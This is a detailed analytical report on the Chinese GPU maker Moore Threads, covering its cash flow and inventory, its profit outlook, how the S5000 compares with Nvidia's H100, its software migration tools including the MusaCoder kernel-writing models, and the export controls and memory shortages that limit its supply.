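Both figures can be right because profit and operating cash flow measure different things. In calculating profit, a company generally counts a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. It counts the cost of a chip only when it sells that chip, so money spent on unsold chips has left the bank but has not yet reduced profit. Operating cash flow is the money that comes in from customers and other everyday sources, minus the money paid to suppliers, staff and the tax authorities.

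In the first quarter, when the outflow was 1.487 billion yuan, three balances in Moore Threads' first-quarter report account for all of it:

- Stock, meaning materials, unfinished products and goods ready for sale, rose from 1.332 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 2.195 billion at the end of March.
- Prepayments, the money that the company had paid suppliers for goods it had not yet received, rose from 1.782 billion to 2.361 billion.
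- The amount that customers owed rose from 434 million to 638 million.

These increases total 1.646 billion yuan, slightly more than the outflow. Most of the cash went into inventory and advance payments, and the increase in money owed by customers was the smallest of the three.

Moore Threads has to pay suppliers early but receives little money from customers in advance. At the end of March, its customers had paid only 57 million yuan in advance, compared with the 2.36 billion yuan it had paid suppliers. 經濟通's *《Ａ股動向》燧原科技回應首三季經營現金流為負* (2026) reports that Enflame gave a similar explanation for its own negative cash flow, saying that chip supplies are tight, so it pays for stock early and receives money from customers late. Enflame was also still making a loss.

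By the end of June, Moore Threads' inventory had reached 3.55 billion yuan, 166% more than at the end of 2025. That was 21% of its total assets, according to 經濟通's *《Ａ股焦點》摩爾線程跌逾1%，上半年虧損大幅收窄，籌劃赴港上市* (2026). In the second quarter, inventory rose by 1.355 billion yuan, about twice the quarter's cash outflow, probably because suppliers delivered goods the company had paid for earlier.

In the first half, Moore Threads collected 1.526 billion yuan from customers, about five times as much as a year earlier but still less than its revenue. It paid suppliers 2.848 billion yuan, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier. The company said it was expanding production and buying more as a result, according to 聯合新聞網's *「陸版輝達」摩爾線程營收年增147.42% 擬赴港上市* (2026). It said it had deliberately increased its inventory to meet demand and secure its supplies.

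That explanation is reasonable, and the jump in sales between July and September supports it. But the stock is very large. Yicai compares it with first-half revenue, and it was about twice as large. Direct costs make a fairer comparison, because companies record stock at cost. Even at the third quarter's faster rate of sales, the June stock would take nearly 14 months to sell.

The DoNews column attributes the cash outflow mainly to growth and expects the cash to return if customers buy the inventory. If demand weakens or a newer chip makes the old ones less attractive, the company will have to reduce the inventory's value in its accounts and record the reduction as a loss. These write-downs totaled 39 million yuan in the first half, about 1% of the inventory. A 10% write-down would be 355 million yuan, more than nine times the company's profit for the first nine months.

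Moore Threads can afford this for a while. At the end of March it had 5.02 billion yuan in cash and another 2.66 billion in short-term financial investments, largely from the Shanghai offering. It also had about 3.5 billion yuan in loans and similar debts at the end of June, but only about 680 million of that was due within a year. Its total liabilities rose from 3.88 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 5.76 billion in September.

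Moore Threads' operations used 4.77 billion yuan in cash over the twelve months to September, or 63% of the net amount it had raised in Shanghai. The company cannot continue at that rate for long without new capital or a large reduction in inventory.

### The 2027 profit target

Moore Threads originally aimed to become profitable in 2027. 高雅 (Gao Ya, 2026), in *摩尔线程发布2026年三季报*, described the third-quarter profit as far ahead of that target, and 东方财富网 used much the same words. The company said more cautiously that progress towards profit had come somewhat earlier.

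The evidence better supports a cautious view of Moore Threads' profitability. The company made a net profit in the first quarter of 2026 but fell back into loss in the second, so one profitable quarter does not establish that it will be profitable for the full year. An August DoNews column argued that a real turning point would require adjusted profit, operating cash flow and gross margin to improve together. In the third quarter, adjusted profit turned positive, but gross margin barely moved and the cash outflow grew from 682 million yuan to 1.14 billion.

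Even so, Moore Threads has a good chance of reporting a net profit for the whole of 2026, a year early. It will do so unless it loses more than 37.7 million yuan in the fourth quarter. An adjusted profit for the year is harder, because it would require an adjusted profit of more than 131 million yuan in the fourth quarter, over six times the third-quarter figure. If its margin and other costs stayed the same, the company would need revenue of about 1.78 billion yuan, 14% more than in the third quarter. Sales have recently grown much faster than that, but research spending has also been rising quickly, and one late cluster delivery could prevent an adjusted profit for the year.

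## What does Moore Threads sell, and how good are its chips?

Moore Threads earns most of its money from the MTT S5000, a GPU for data centres. On paper, the S5000 has about half the AI computing speed and half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. At least one large customer considers the chip good enough to have installed 20,000 of them in a single cluster. Its performance in practice is harder to judge, because almost every speed figure comes from Moore Threads itself.

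Customers can buy the S5000 as a single module, as a set of eight, in a complete server or in one of the company's KUAE computing clusters. Moore Threads also sells gaming cards and a laptop called the AIBOOK, but these bring in little of its revenue.

### One design for several jobs

A "full-function" GPU handles video and scientific calculations as well as graphics and AI. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S5000*, advertises a chip with circuits that can decode 160 high-definition video streams at once and support for the very precise numbers that molecular simulations need. *Импортозамещение Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, says the chip also supports ray tracing, which produces realistic lighting by calculating the paths of light rays.

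A chip built only for AI uses most of its area to multiply large grids of numbers, which is the bulk of the work in a language model. On a full-function chip, the graphics and video circuits are idle during that work but still take up space and cost money to make. Moore Threads also has to write and maintain software for four kinds of work instead of one.

Robot training is a good example of what a customer gains. Developers usually train a robot in a simulation first, which requires a computer to calculate the physics, draw what the robot's cameras would see and run the AI model that controls the robot. At a product event in May 2026, Moore Threads showed a robot dog doing a somersault after training in such a simulation, with all three tasks running on one GPU. The Korean news site OhmyNews described the event in *엔비디아 없이 돌아가는 중국 GPU 생태계, 한국엔 기회인가 위기인가* (2026) and reported that training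 was 40 times as fast as on ordinary processors. This comparison is weak because a developer's real alternative is an Nvidia GPU, and Nvidia also sells GPUs that can do all three tasks.

Most buyers probably want the S5000 for language models and rarely use the graphics circuits they pay for. Moore Threads' next generation instead has one chip for AI and another for graphics.

### The S5000 beside Nvidia's H100

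The S5000 figures below come from Moore Threads, as 蔡紹堅 (Cai Shaojian) reports them in *摩爾線程營收大增243% 公司：得益於AI蓬勃發展* (2026), and the H100 figures come from Nvidia. All the speeds are theoretical maximums.

| | MTT S5000 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 1,000 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS |
| Links to other GPUs | 784 GB a second | 900 GB a second |
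| Number formats | FP8 to FP64 | FP8 to FP64 |

One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second. An FP8 number takes up 8 bits and an FP64 number takes up 64. AI developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers because chips process them faster and small rounding errors rarely harm a language model. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers.

The S5000 has about 51% of the H100's peak speed (1,000 TFLOPS against 1,979) when neither chip skips any calculations. 오마이뉴스 put it at only about 25% because it used an H100 figure of 3,958 TFLOPS, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half of the calculations because the numbers involved are zero.

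The gap in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, is about as large and harder to work around. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to read much of the model from memory again for each token. When reading the user's prompt, the GPU can process many tokens together, so calculation speed matters more. The S5000 should therefore do relatively well at training and reading long prompts, and worse at writing long answers.

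### Moore Threads' speed claims

The S5000's product page compares it with "leading international flagship" products. The page's notes list specifications for three of these without naming them, and the specifications match Nvidia's H100, its older A100 from 2020, and the H20, a version that Nvidia slowed down so that it could sell it in China. The H20 calculates with 16-bit numbers at only 15% of the H100's speed, so it is much easier to beat at tasks that need a lot of calculation.

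Moore Threads makes these claims against its baselines:

- In training image and language models, the S5000 reaches more than 74% of the baseline's performance.
- In generating video, it reaches between 64% and 79%.
- In reading prompts of about 16,000 tokens, it is 2.5 times as fast.
- In two scientific programs, one for simulating molecules and one for testing how drugs bind to proteins, it is 1.7 and 8.1 times as fast.

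The claim about prompts almost certainly refers to the H20. The S5000 has more than three times the H20's speed with 8-bit numbers but only half the H100's calculating speed, so it could hardly beat the H100 by 2.5 times at a task that depends on calculation. The 74% figure for training would be impressive if the comparison is with an H100, but disappointing if it is with an A100.

Moore Threads gives more detail about a test with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for other businesses. On 48 GPUs, each S5000 assigned to reading prompts processed at least 4,000 tokens a second, and each one assigned to writing answers produced at least 1,000. Users waited an average of at most 100 milliseconds for each new token. At that limit, a user receives ten tokens a second, so one GPU could write answers for about 100 people at once. The test conditions were respectable, but SiliconFlow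 was not an independent tester, because it is a partner that supplied part of the software.

Other published results show that the S5000 calculates correctly but reveal little about its speed, since a slow chip can also produce accurate results. In a project with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, engineers trained a robot-control model called RoboBrain 2.5 on Moore Threads chips and came within 0.62% of the result from an H100 cluster, according to OhmyNews. Moore Threads reports a similar gap of 0.6% for a large language model over its first 30,000 training steps. Accuracy matters because subtle arithmetic errors can ruin months of training.

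Global Times reports that the first S5000 clusters passed national security and reliability evaluations. Passing helps with sales to the state, but the evaluations did not test speed. The closest thing to outside evidence on speed is a Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology study of alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips. ServerNews' *JD Cloud и Moore Threads совместно создадут кластер* (2026) reports that the study found attractive results for Moore Threads and MetaX. ServerNews dates the study to December 2025, when the S5000 was new, so it may have covered an older chip.

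### How thousands of GPUs work as one

A large language model doesn't fit on one GPU. Storing a model's 236 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) at 8 bits each takes nearly all the memory of three S5000s, and training takes several times as much. Speed is an even bigger reason to use a cluster, since one GPU would need centuries to train a model that size.

Each server in a KUAE cluster holds eight S5000s, joined by MTLink, the company's own fast connection. A network connects the servers. Software splits a copy of the model across each group of GPUs and gives each group different training text. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups combine their results so that they all start the next step with the same updated model.

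Each training step takes as long as its slowest part, so one faulty GPU or overloaded cable can delay thousands of other GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, parts fail often. Moore Threads says its system finds and replaces failed or unusually slow servers, and that this raises the success rate of training runs on 10,000 GPUs by more than 30%.

Engineers measure the result as model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. The chips lose the rest to waiting, moving data and repeating work. Moore Threads claims more than 60% on the S5000 for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, and more than 40% for a 236-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model uses only a few of its specialised parts to process each token, which saves calculation but requires more communication between GPUs.

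A cluster of 20,000 GPUs at 60% utilisation does as much useful work as 30,000 at 40%, without the cost or electricity of the extra 10,000 chips. Moore Threads also claims that a cluster keeps up to 95% of its efficiency as it grows to 10,000 GPUs, so at best it would do the work of about 9,500 GPUs with no scaling losses. If both figures hold for customers, Moore Threads' cluster engineering is better than its chip specifications would suggest. But at equal utilisation, a buyer still needs about two S5000s to match one H100.

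### What customers have received, and what they plan

The first KUAE clusters had 1,000 S4000 GPUs, an earlier type, according to a Tom's Hardware report at their launch.

On 6 December 2026, the day before the one-year lock-up ended, Moore Threads disclosed that it had delivered all 20,000 S5000s for one customer's cluster. IT之家's *摩尔线程交付 2 万卡全功能 GPU 刷新单体纪录，集群点亮用于大模型训练* relays that the customer, which the company did not name, ordered through server makers and distributors and reported that all the equipment was in place and switched on. The cluster will mainly train large models, but it had not yet started. *Импортозамещение Nvidia* slightly overstated its progress by describing it as already in operation.

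This is Moore Threads' largest delivery to a single cluster, and strong evidence that the company can make and ship the S5000 in volume. It mainly supplied the GPUs while the customer led the construction, which should make the sale more profitable than a complete cluster with servers bought from other companies. The 20,000 figure is a total for several orders, so earlier quarters may already include part of the revenue.

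The planned 100,000-GPU cluster with JD.com is five times as large but at a much earlier stage. JD Cloud announced it on 9 September 2026, according to Yicai's *拥抱国产，京东云拟建设摩尔线程十万卡GPU智算集群* (2026). JD would use the cluster to train and run its own models and to sell computing time to other companies. Caixin's *京东押注物理AI 和摩尔线程建十万卡国产智算集群* (2026) connects it to JD's push into "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the real world.

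JD has already built a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with Moore Threads and other partners, as 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】京東啟動「物理AI加速計劃」，擬5年內採購300萬台機器人* (2026) reports. The larger cluster was still at the planning stage on 4 November, when Cao Peng, the head of JD's technology committee, described it at a conference that IT之家 covered. ServerNews adds that the partners had not disclosed which chip it would use, so construction might wait for a newer chip than the S5000.

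The 660-million-yuan KUAE contract of March 2026 gives a rough estimate of what JD's cluster would cost. Industry observers thought the KUAE cluster probably had about 10,000 GPUs, according to 聯合新聞網's *京東雲以摩爾線程GPU為底座 建設十萬卡智算集群* (2026). If so, the customer paid about 66,000 yuan per GPU, including servers and network. At that price, JD's 100,000-GPU cluster would cost 6.6 billion yuan, twice Moore Threads' revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The plan could greatly increase the company's sales, but JD has not announced a binding order.

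### Moving software from CUDA to MUSA

Most AI software ran first on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. MUSA is Moore Threads' equivalent, and the company has to persuade customers that switching to it will not take months of work.

How hard it is to switch from Nvidia's chips depends on how a customer wrote its software. Most researchers use PyTorch, a free toolkit with thousands of ready-made operations, called operators, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Each operator relies on kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. If MUSA has a good kernel for every operator a program uses, the researcher has little to change. But companies that want the highest speed often write their own kernels for Nvidia's chips, and they would have to convert them.

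Moore Threads' MUSIFY tool converts CUDA code automatically. Developers can also write new kernels in MUSA C, a language close to Nvidia's, or in Triton, a simpler language that works on several makers' chips. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】摩爾線程快速完成對阿里Qwen3.5模型全面適配* reports that the company offered both languages for running Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model.

Moore Threads promises migration at "near-zero cost" and says MUSIFY cuts weeks of work to hours. At the May event, the company said that MUSA supported all 3,194 PyTorch operators and that most CUDA programs would run without code changes, according to 오마이뉴스. It made a similar promise about the S4000 in 2023, when TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S4000 48GB AI GPU* reported "zero-cost" use of CUDA software.

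A chip that supports every operator can run a program, but may run it slowly. A kernel tuned for the H100's memory and circuits can give the right answer on an S5000 and still waste most of the chip's speed. Moore Threads has concentrated on the most important kernels, and claims 95% efficiency for its version of FlashAttention 3, which handles one of the most demanding calculations in a language model.

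The company often announces "Day-0" support, meaning that a new AI model runs on its chips on the day of release. It did so in November 2026 for H3-Image, an image generator from MiniMax. According to IT之家's *Day-0 支持：摩尔线程完成 MiniMax H3-Image 图像生成模型适配*, Moore Threads' engineers could reuse the main kernels and communication software they had already written for MiniMax's earlier H3 model. This approach is sensible and helps customers, but a customer with an unusual model of its own could not count on Moore Threads' staff having done the hard part in advance.

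Cheng, Lu and colleagues, who work for Moore Threads, contradict the company's marketing in *MusaCoder* (2026). They say that the amount of work needed to move and tune new operators by hand is a major challenge for newer platforms, including MUSA, and that these platforms have little example code and few reliable testing tools. Engineers who use MUSA every day have less reason to misrepresent this problem than the marketing department does.

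Some outside evidence supports the company's claims. 오마이뉴스 reports that SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has added MUSA to its main version. Its maintainers are unlikely to have accepted code that did not work. Global Times relays the company's figure of more than 800,000 MUSA developers, which is less informative because it does not show how many of them use MUSA regularly or for large projects.

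Customers remain cautious. Zhang acknowledged in July 2026 that Chinese model companies often worry that training on domestic hardware will slow them down, according to 聯合新聞網. Zhipu said in August that domestic chips had matched mainstream Nvidia GPUs in efficiency and cost per token, but it was talking about Chinese chips in general and about running finished models, which is easier than training them. Detailed accounts from customers who moved a large program to MUSA without the company's help are hard to find. Until some appear, it is safer to assume that ordinary PyTorch programs move fairly easily and highly tuned ones still need weeks of expert work.

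### Teaching an AI model to write kernels

Moore Threads hopes that AI can do much of this expert work. It says its programming tool MUSACODE generated and tested 12,015 operators in 30 days. *MusaCoder*, a June 2026 paper, explains how the company trained two models to write kernels for both CUDA and MUSA.

The engineers began with two open models from Alibaba, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. Training then had three stages:

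1. The models studied examples of kernels, explanations of how GPUs work, and reports of bugs with their corrections.
2. The models wrote many kernels for each task, and the engineers trained them further on four to eight different correct versions. Keeping only the best version had made the models' answers too uniform.
3. The models practised by trial and error. An automatic system called MooreEval compiled each kernel, ran it, compared its output with PyTorch's and measured its speed.

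In the third stage, a kernel scored −1 if it failed to run, gave only wrong answers or called PyTorch's own operators, which counted as cheating. A partly correct kernel scored between −0.5 and 0, and a fully correct one scored at least 1, with a bonus for running faster than PyTorch. Later in training, the model could read the error messages and try again, for up to three attempts. The first attempt counted for 75% of the main score and the best attempt for 25%, so that the model would not learn to write careless first attempts and rely on corrections.

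The engineers' most important technical fix was a method called MirrorPop. During this kind of training, the model drifts away from the version that generated the answers, and if the two differ too much, those answers can distort the updates. The usual check averages the differences across an answer, so a token that has become ten times as likely cancels out one that has become a tenth as likely. MirrorPop avoids this by measuring the size of each difference and ignoring its direction. When the engineers removed it, the larger model's success rate fell from 93.2% to 86.0%.

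That success rate comes from KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks in which a model must replace PyTorch code with its own kernels. Each model made eight attempts at every task. The last column shows the share of attempts that were correct and more than 10% faster than PyTorch's standard mode.

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Correct attempts | Correct and faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusaCoder 27B | 93.2% | 88.6% | 15.0% |
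| MusaCoder 9B | 83.6% | 77.2% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 87.2% | 77.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, before training | 67.2% | 35.6% | 3.4% |

The larger model did best on every measure here, and its lead was widest on the hardest tasks, where it solved 72% and Claude solved 54%. But 85% of its attempts were either wrong or no more than 10% faster than PyTorch. It is useful to engineers, but they would still have to tune many kernels themselves.

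Cheng and colleagues also write that the smaller model slightly beat Claude on speed, with 12.6%, but their results table gives 5.4%, less than half of Claude's figure. The table is probably right, because its results for easy, medium and hard tasks average to 5.4%.

The comparison with Claude favours MusaCoder in two ways. The engineers wrote some of the training material to match the patterns of KernelBench tasks, and they used MooreEval both to train their own models and to grade every model in the comparison. Claude, a general-purpose model, had no such preparation. Every author works for Moore Threads, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the comparison.

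The training matters to S5000 buyers mainly because it worked at all. The team ran it on 512 S5000s in 64 servers, using common tools such as PyTorch, Megatron and SGLang. Training by trial and error is demanding because the cluster has to keep generating answers, testing them and updating the model. The run is good evidence that the S5000 can handle modern training methods, at least when the company's own engineers are there to fix problems.

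### The next generation, and the record of the MTT S80

On 20 December 2025, Moore Threads presented Huagang, the successor to the S5000's architecture and the basis for two chips, Huashan for AI and Lushan for graphics. The company placed Huashan between Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell in calculating speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *ムーアスレッドが次世代チップ発表､加速する中国の国産AI半導体開発*. Zhang said that a new instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out, gave 50% more computing power from the same area of silicon and ten times the energy efficiency. A tenfold gain in efficiency without a better manufacturing process would be extraordinary, and the figure probably applies only to particular tasks.

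Lushan is due to appear first. Moore Threads plans to show it on 29 December 2026 at its annual developer conference in Beijing, where it expects to present more than ten products, technologies and services, according to National Business Daily's *摩尔线程MDC 2026定档12月29日至30日，将发布10余项新品、技术及解决方案* (2026). The company promises that Lushan will be 15 times as fast as the MTT S80, its 2022 gaming card, in big-budget games, 50 times as fast in ray tracing and 64 times as fast in AI calculations.

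It has also promised four times the S80's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB* (2026) calculates that this would be 64 GB, a figure the company has not confirmed. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. Games rarely need so much memory, but people who run AI models at home do. *RTX 5090, подвинься* (2026), another ixbt.com article, estimates that a 27-billion-parameter model needs up to 30 GB with 8-bit numbers, which nearly fills the Nvidia card.

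The S80's early test results are a reason to doubt such figures. The product sheet, Moore Threads' *MTT S80*, advertised smooth play in 4K and a speed of 14.4 TFLOPS, which put the card close to Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060. When Chinese reviewers tested it in November 2022, it performed more like the GTX 1060, a 2016 card, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2022). The RTX 3060 was between 2.6 and 7.5 times as fast, depending on the test. The S80 also drew 115 watts when idle. The reviewers suspected a problem with its drivers, the software that connects a card to the operating system and games.

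They were probably right, because better drivers later made the same hardware much faster. Moore Threads said in December 2025 that the S80 had reached 3.4 times its launch performance in a benchmark. The company does fix its software, but the first buyers had to wait years for the speed that the specifications had suggested. Anyone who buys one of its new AI chips based on a TFLOPS figure takes the same risk.

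The S80's improvement also makes the "15 times" claim for Lushan ambiguous. If the company means 15 times the S80's speed at launch, Lushan would be about 4.4 times as fast as an S80 with current drivers. Even then, it would be about five times as fast as the RTX 3060 in one 4K test from 2022, in which the RTX 3060 was three times as fast as the S80.

TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026) also calls for proper testing once the Lushan card reaches shops. Reviewers will be able to buy one and publish results within days, as they did with the S80. The S5000 goes mainly to data-centre customers, who have little reason to publish comparisons with Nvidia's chips.

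## What limits how many chips it can make and sell?

Supply is the main limit on Moore Threads in late 2026. China has too few factories that can make advanced chips, and too little of the fast memory those chips need, for all the Chinese companies that want both. Demand is strong, partly because few of Nvidia's AI chips reach the mainland, but decisions in Washington and Beijing could quickly change that.

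Li Panpan (2023) of the trade publication JW Insights describes Moore Threads as "fabless", meaning that it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the GPU's circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A memory maker supplies stacks of fast memory. A packaging company joins the GPU and the memory into one component, and a server maker builds eight of these components into a machine. The scarcest part limits output, because a GPU can't be used without memory.

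### The Entity List designation

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put Moore Threads on the Entity List with effect from 17 October 2023. The bureau's notice, *Entity List Additions* (2023), names 13 Chinese companies. Three are Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai, and seven carry the name of Moore Threads' rival Biren. The bureau said it listed all 13 because they help to develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance.

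Suppliers need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The 13 companies also received a "footnote 4" designation, which matters more to a chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that this designation extends the rules to foreign goods that use American technology or were made with it.

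TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, uses American machines and software in its factories, so any chip it made for Moore Threads would come under US rules even if the chip never entered the United States. TSMC would have to apply for a licence and would expect a refusal. A South Korean memory maker that uses American equipment has the same problem.

The change was abrupt, though goods already on their way on 17 October could still arrive without a new licence until 16 November. It is also hard to reverse, because the committee that decides, drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

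The designation does not stop Moore Threads from selling chips in China, and separate US rules govern investment in its shares. Zhang wrote to staff soon afterwards that "there is no darkest moment for Chinese GPUs". HK01 reports that the company said in its Shanghai prospectus that it had adjusted its supply chain strategy in response to geopolitical changes. That statement does not identify which suppliers it dropped or who replaced them.

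### Who makes the GPUs?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the most likely manufacturer of the S5000, but this is an inference. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as the country's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.) Most leading AI chips use a process of 7 nanometres or less, and any foreign foundry would need a US licence to make them for Moore Threads.

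The timing also suggests that a Chinese factory makes the S5000. Moore Threads could not deliver the chip in volume until June 2025, according to *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了*, an article by 董必政 (Dong Bizheng, 2026) on the business site Huxiu. That was 20 months after the designation. Wafers bought beforehand might have covered some early orders, but they could hardly account for the 20,000 GPUs delivered to one customer.

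The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* cites a source who told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and the report does not link them to Moore Threads. A company on the Entity List would have found such access harder to use than a company not on the list.

That route largely closed on 19 November 2026, when new US rules took effect. Foundries could previously show that a design fell outside the controls by checking its computing power and other features. They must now presume that the advanced chips of affected Chinese customers are controlled. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that this presumption extends to 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are about ten years old. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors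 and no high-bandwidth memory is not automatically exempt. Designers on the US government's approved list get easier treatment, but no mainland Chinese firm is on it.

TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. It generally offers these customers 28- and 40-nanometre processes instead, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip.

Moore Threads probably lost little directly, because it already needed a licence. The indirect effect could be larger, because designers that TSMC turns away will want SMIC's capacity. In July, 15 chipmakers were already competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, according to the headline of Liang and Li (2026).

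### Why SMIC cannot easily make more

SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices, which it called "fairer pricing". That figure covers all of SMIC's factories, including those that make simple chips, so it isn't a measure of how full the 7-nanometre lines were. Those lines may well have been fuller, because they have the most determined customers.

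The deeper problem is equipment, because US sanctions keep SMIC from getting the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026) reports that SMIC has nevertheless reached 7- and 5-nanometre-class processes with older machines. These need more passes over each wafer to print the same detail, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

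Even permitted equipment can take more than 24 months to reach SMIC, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). At that pace, a machine ordered in November 2026 would not arrive until about the end of 2028.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that he thinks computing chips might stay scarce even after that. Zhao has an interest in predicting a shortage, because SMIC sells this capacity and gains when customers fear missing out, but its record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion supports the claim that demand is strong.

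A person in the GPU industry told Dong that the biggest Chinese companies get most of the capacity and smaller ones get little. Moore Threads is larger than some of the start-ups competing for it but much smaller than Huawei, whose Ascend AI chips come from SMIC's most advanced lines.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may be even harder to get than wafers. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that they can exchange data with the processor very quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and America's Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

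The US tightened controls on sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Chinese chip companies have since turned increasingly to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei ships its own HBM but has not named the source.

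The main domestic hope is CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. In October it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, within about two months. Only 20% to 30% of the chips coming off its line met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. If processing a wafer cost both companies the same, each usable chip would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

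CXMT also gives up very profitable sales of ordinary memory when it uses wafers for HBM, and it has to discard or rework most of what it makes from them. Its gross margin was 89.53% in the third quarter on revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸DRAM巨頭獲重估？*. Chinese HBM is therefore unlikely to be cheap soon.

Morgan Stanley analysts expect HBM3E supply to be the biggest bottleneck for Chinese AI GPUs in 2027, Dong reports. One reason is that the three foreign makers are moving to the next generation, HBM4, which will leave less HBM3E to buy.

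The S5000 probably uses an older generation of memory than HBM3E, because it reads its memory at only a third of the speed of Nvidia's H200, which uses HBM3E. The shortage may therefore hurt Moore Threads most when it tries to produce Huashan, its next AI chip. The company has promised that Huashan will have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Hopper generation, which would be very hard to achieve with older memory.

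### Packaging and servers

Ordinary packaging cannot carry data fast enough between a GPU and its HBM, so the packaging company has to place them side by side on a thin base with thousands of very fine connections. TSMC does this for Nvidia but will not do it for affected Chinese designers without a licence. The November rules also make it harder for independent packaging firms to show that a chip falls outside the controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Moore Threads' realistic choice is a mainland packaging company.

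Some rivals have financial ties to such suppliers. Iluvatar CoreX owns part of SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微), a Chinese packaging company, and recorded a gain of 760 million yuan on the stake in the first half of 2026. Iluvatar, which is listed in Hong Kong, also has a share scheme that can reward its suppliers of wafers, packaging and design software. Dong reports that Hong Kong's rules allow this and that Biren can do the same. A Hong Kong listing might give Moore Threads a similar way to win suppliers' loyalty, although the company has not given this as a reason for listing.

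Server assembly looks like the easiest step. Several Chinese firms build AI servers, and the customer for the 20,000-GPU cluster ordered through server makers and distributors. But every server also needs ordinary memory, which has become expensive, judging by CXMT's margins. Zhao does not expect supply to catch up with demand until the middle or end of 2028.

### Stockpiles and higher prices

When parts are scarce, chip companies buy early and pay in advance. Their stock includes wafers, HBM and half-finished chips, while their prepayments reserve space at foundries and packaging plants. Dong gives these figures for the end of June 2026, in billions of yuan:

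| | Stock | Prepayments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 8.25 | 2.91 | 11.16 |
| Moore Threads | 3.55 | 1.34 | 4.89 |
| MetaX | 1.43 | 2.20 | 3.63 |

Moore Threads' prepayments fell by about 1 billion yuan between March and June while its inventory grew, so the company was probably getting at least some of the parts it had ordered.

Its inventory is large but not unusual for the industry. At both Moore Threads and Cambricon, June inventory was about 2.3 times the following quarter's revenue. Cambricon then bought more, and its inventory reached 11.67 billion yuan by the end of September, according to the technology site Yesky's *寒武纪披露2026三季报* (2026).

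Finished products made up 85 million yuan of Cambricon's June inventory, or about 1%. Dong takes this as evidence that Cambricon's chips sell as soon as they are ready. Dong adds that Moore Threads' inventory has a very similar make-up, but gives no figures. If that is right, most of Moore Threads' inventory is parts held until other parts arrive, rather than unsold cards. The parts could still lose value if memory prices fell.

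Scarcity has also raised costs, and Su Yang cites HBM as a reason for Moore Threads' lower gross margin. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar had raised the prices of current and coming chips by 20% to 50%. It did not list Moore Threads among them. If Moore Threads kept its prices steady while memory became more expensive, that would help explain why its margin fell so suddenly in the second quarter.

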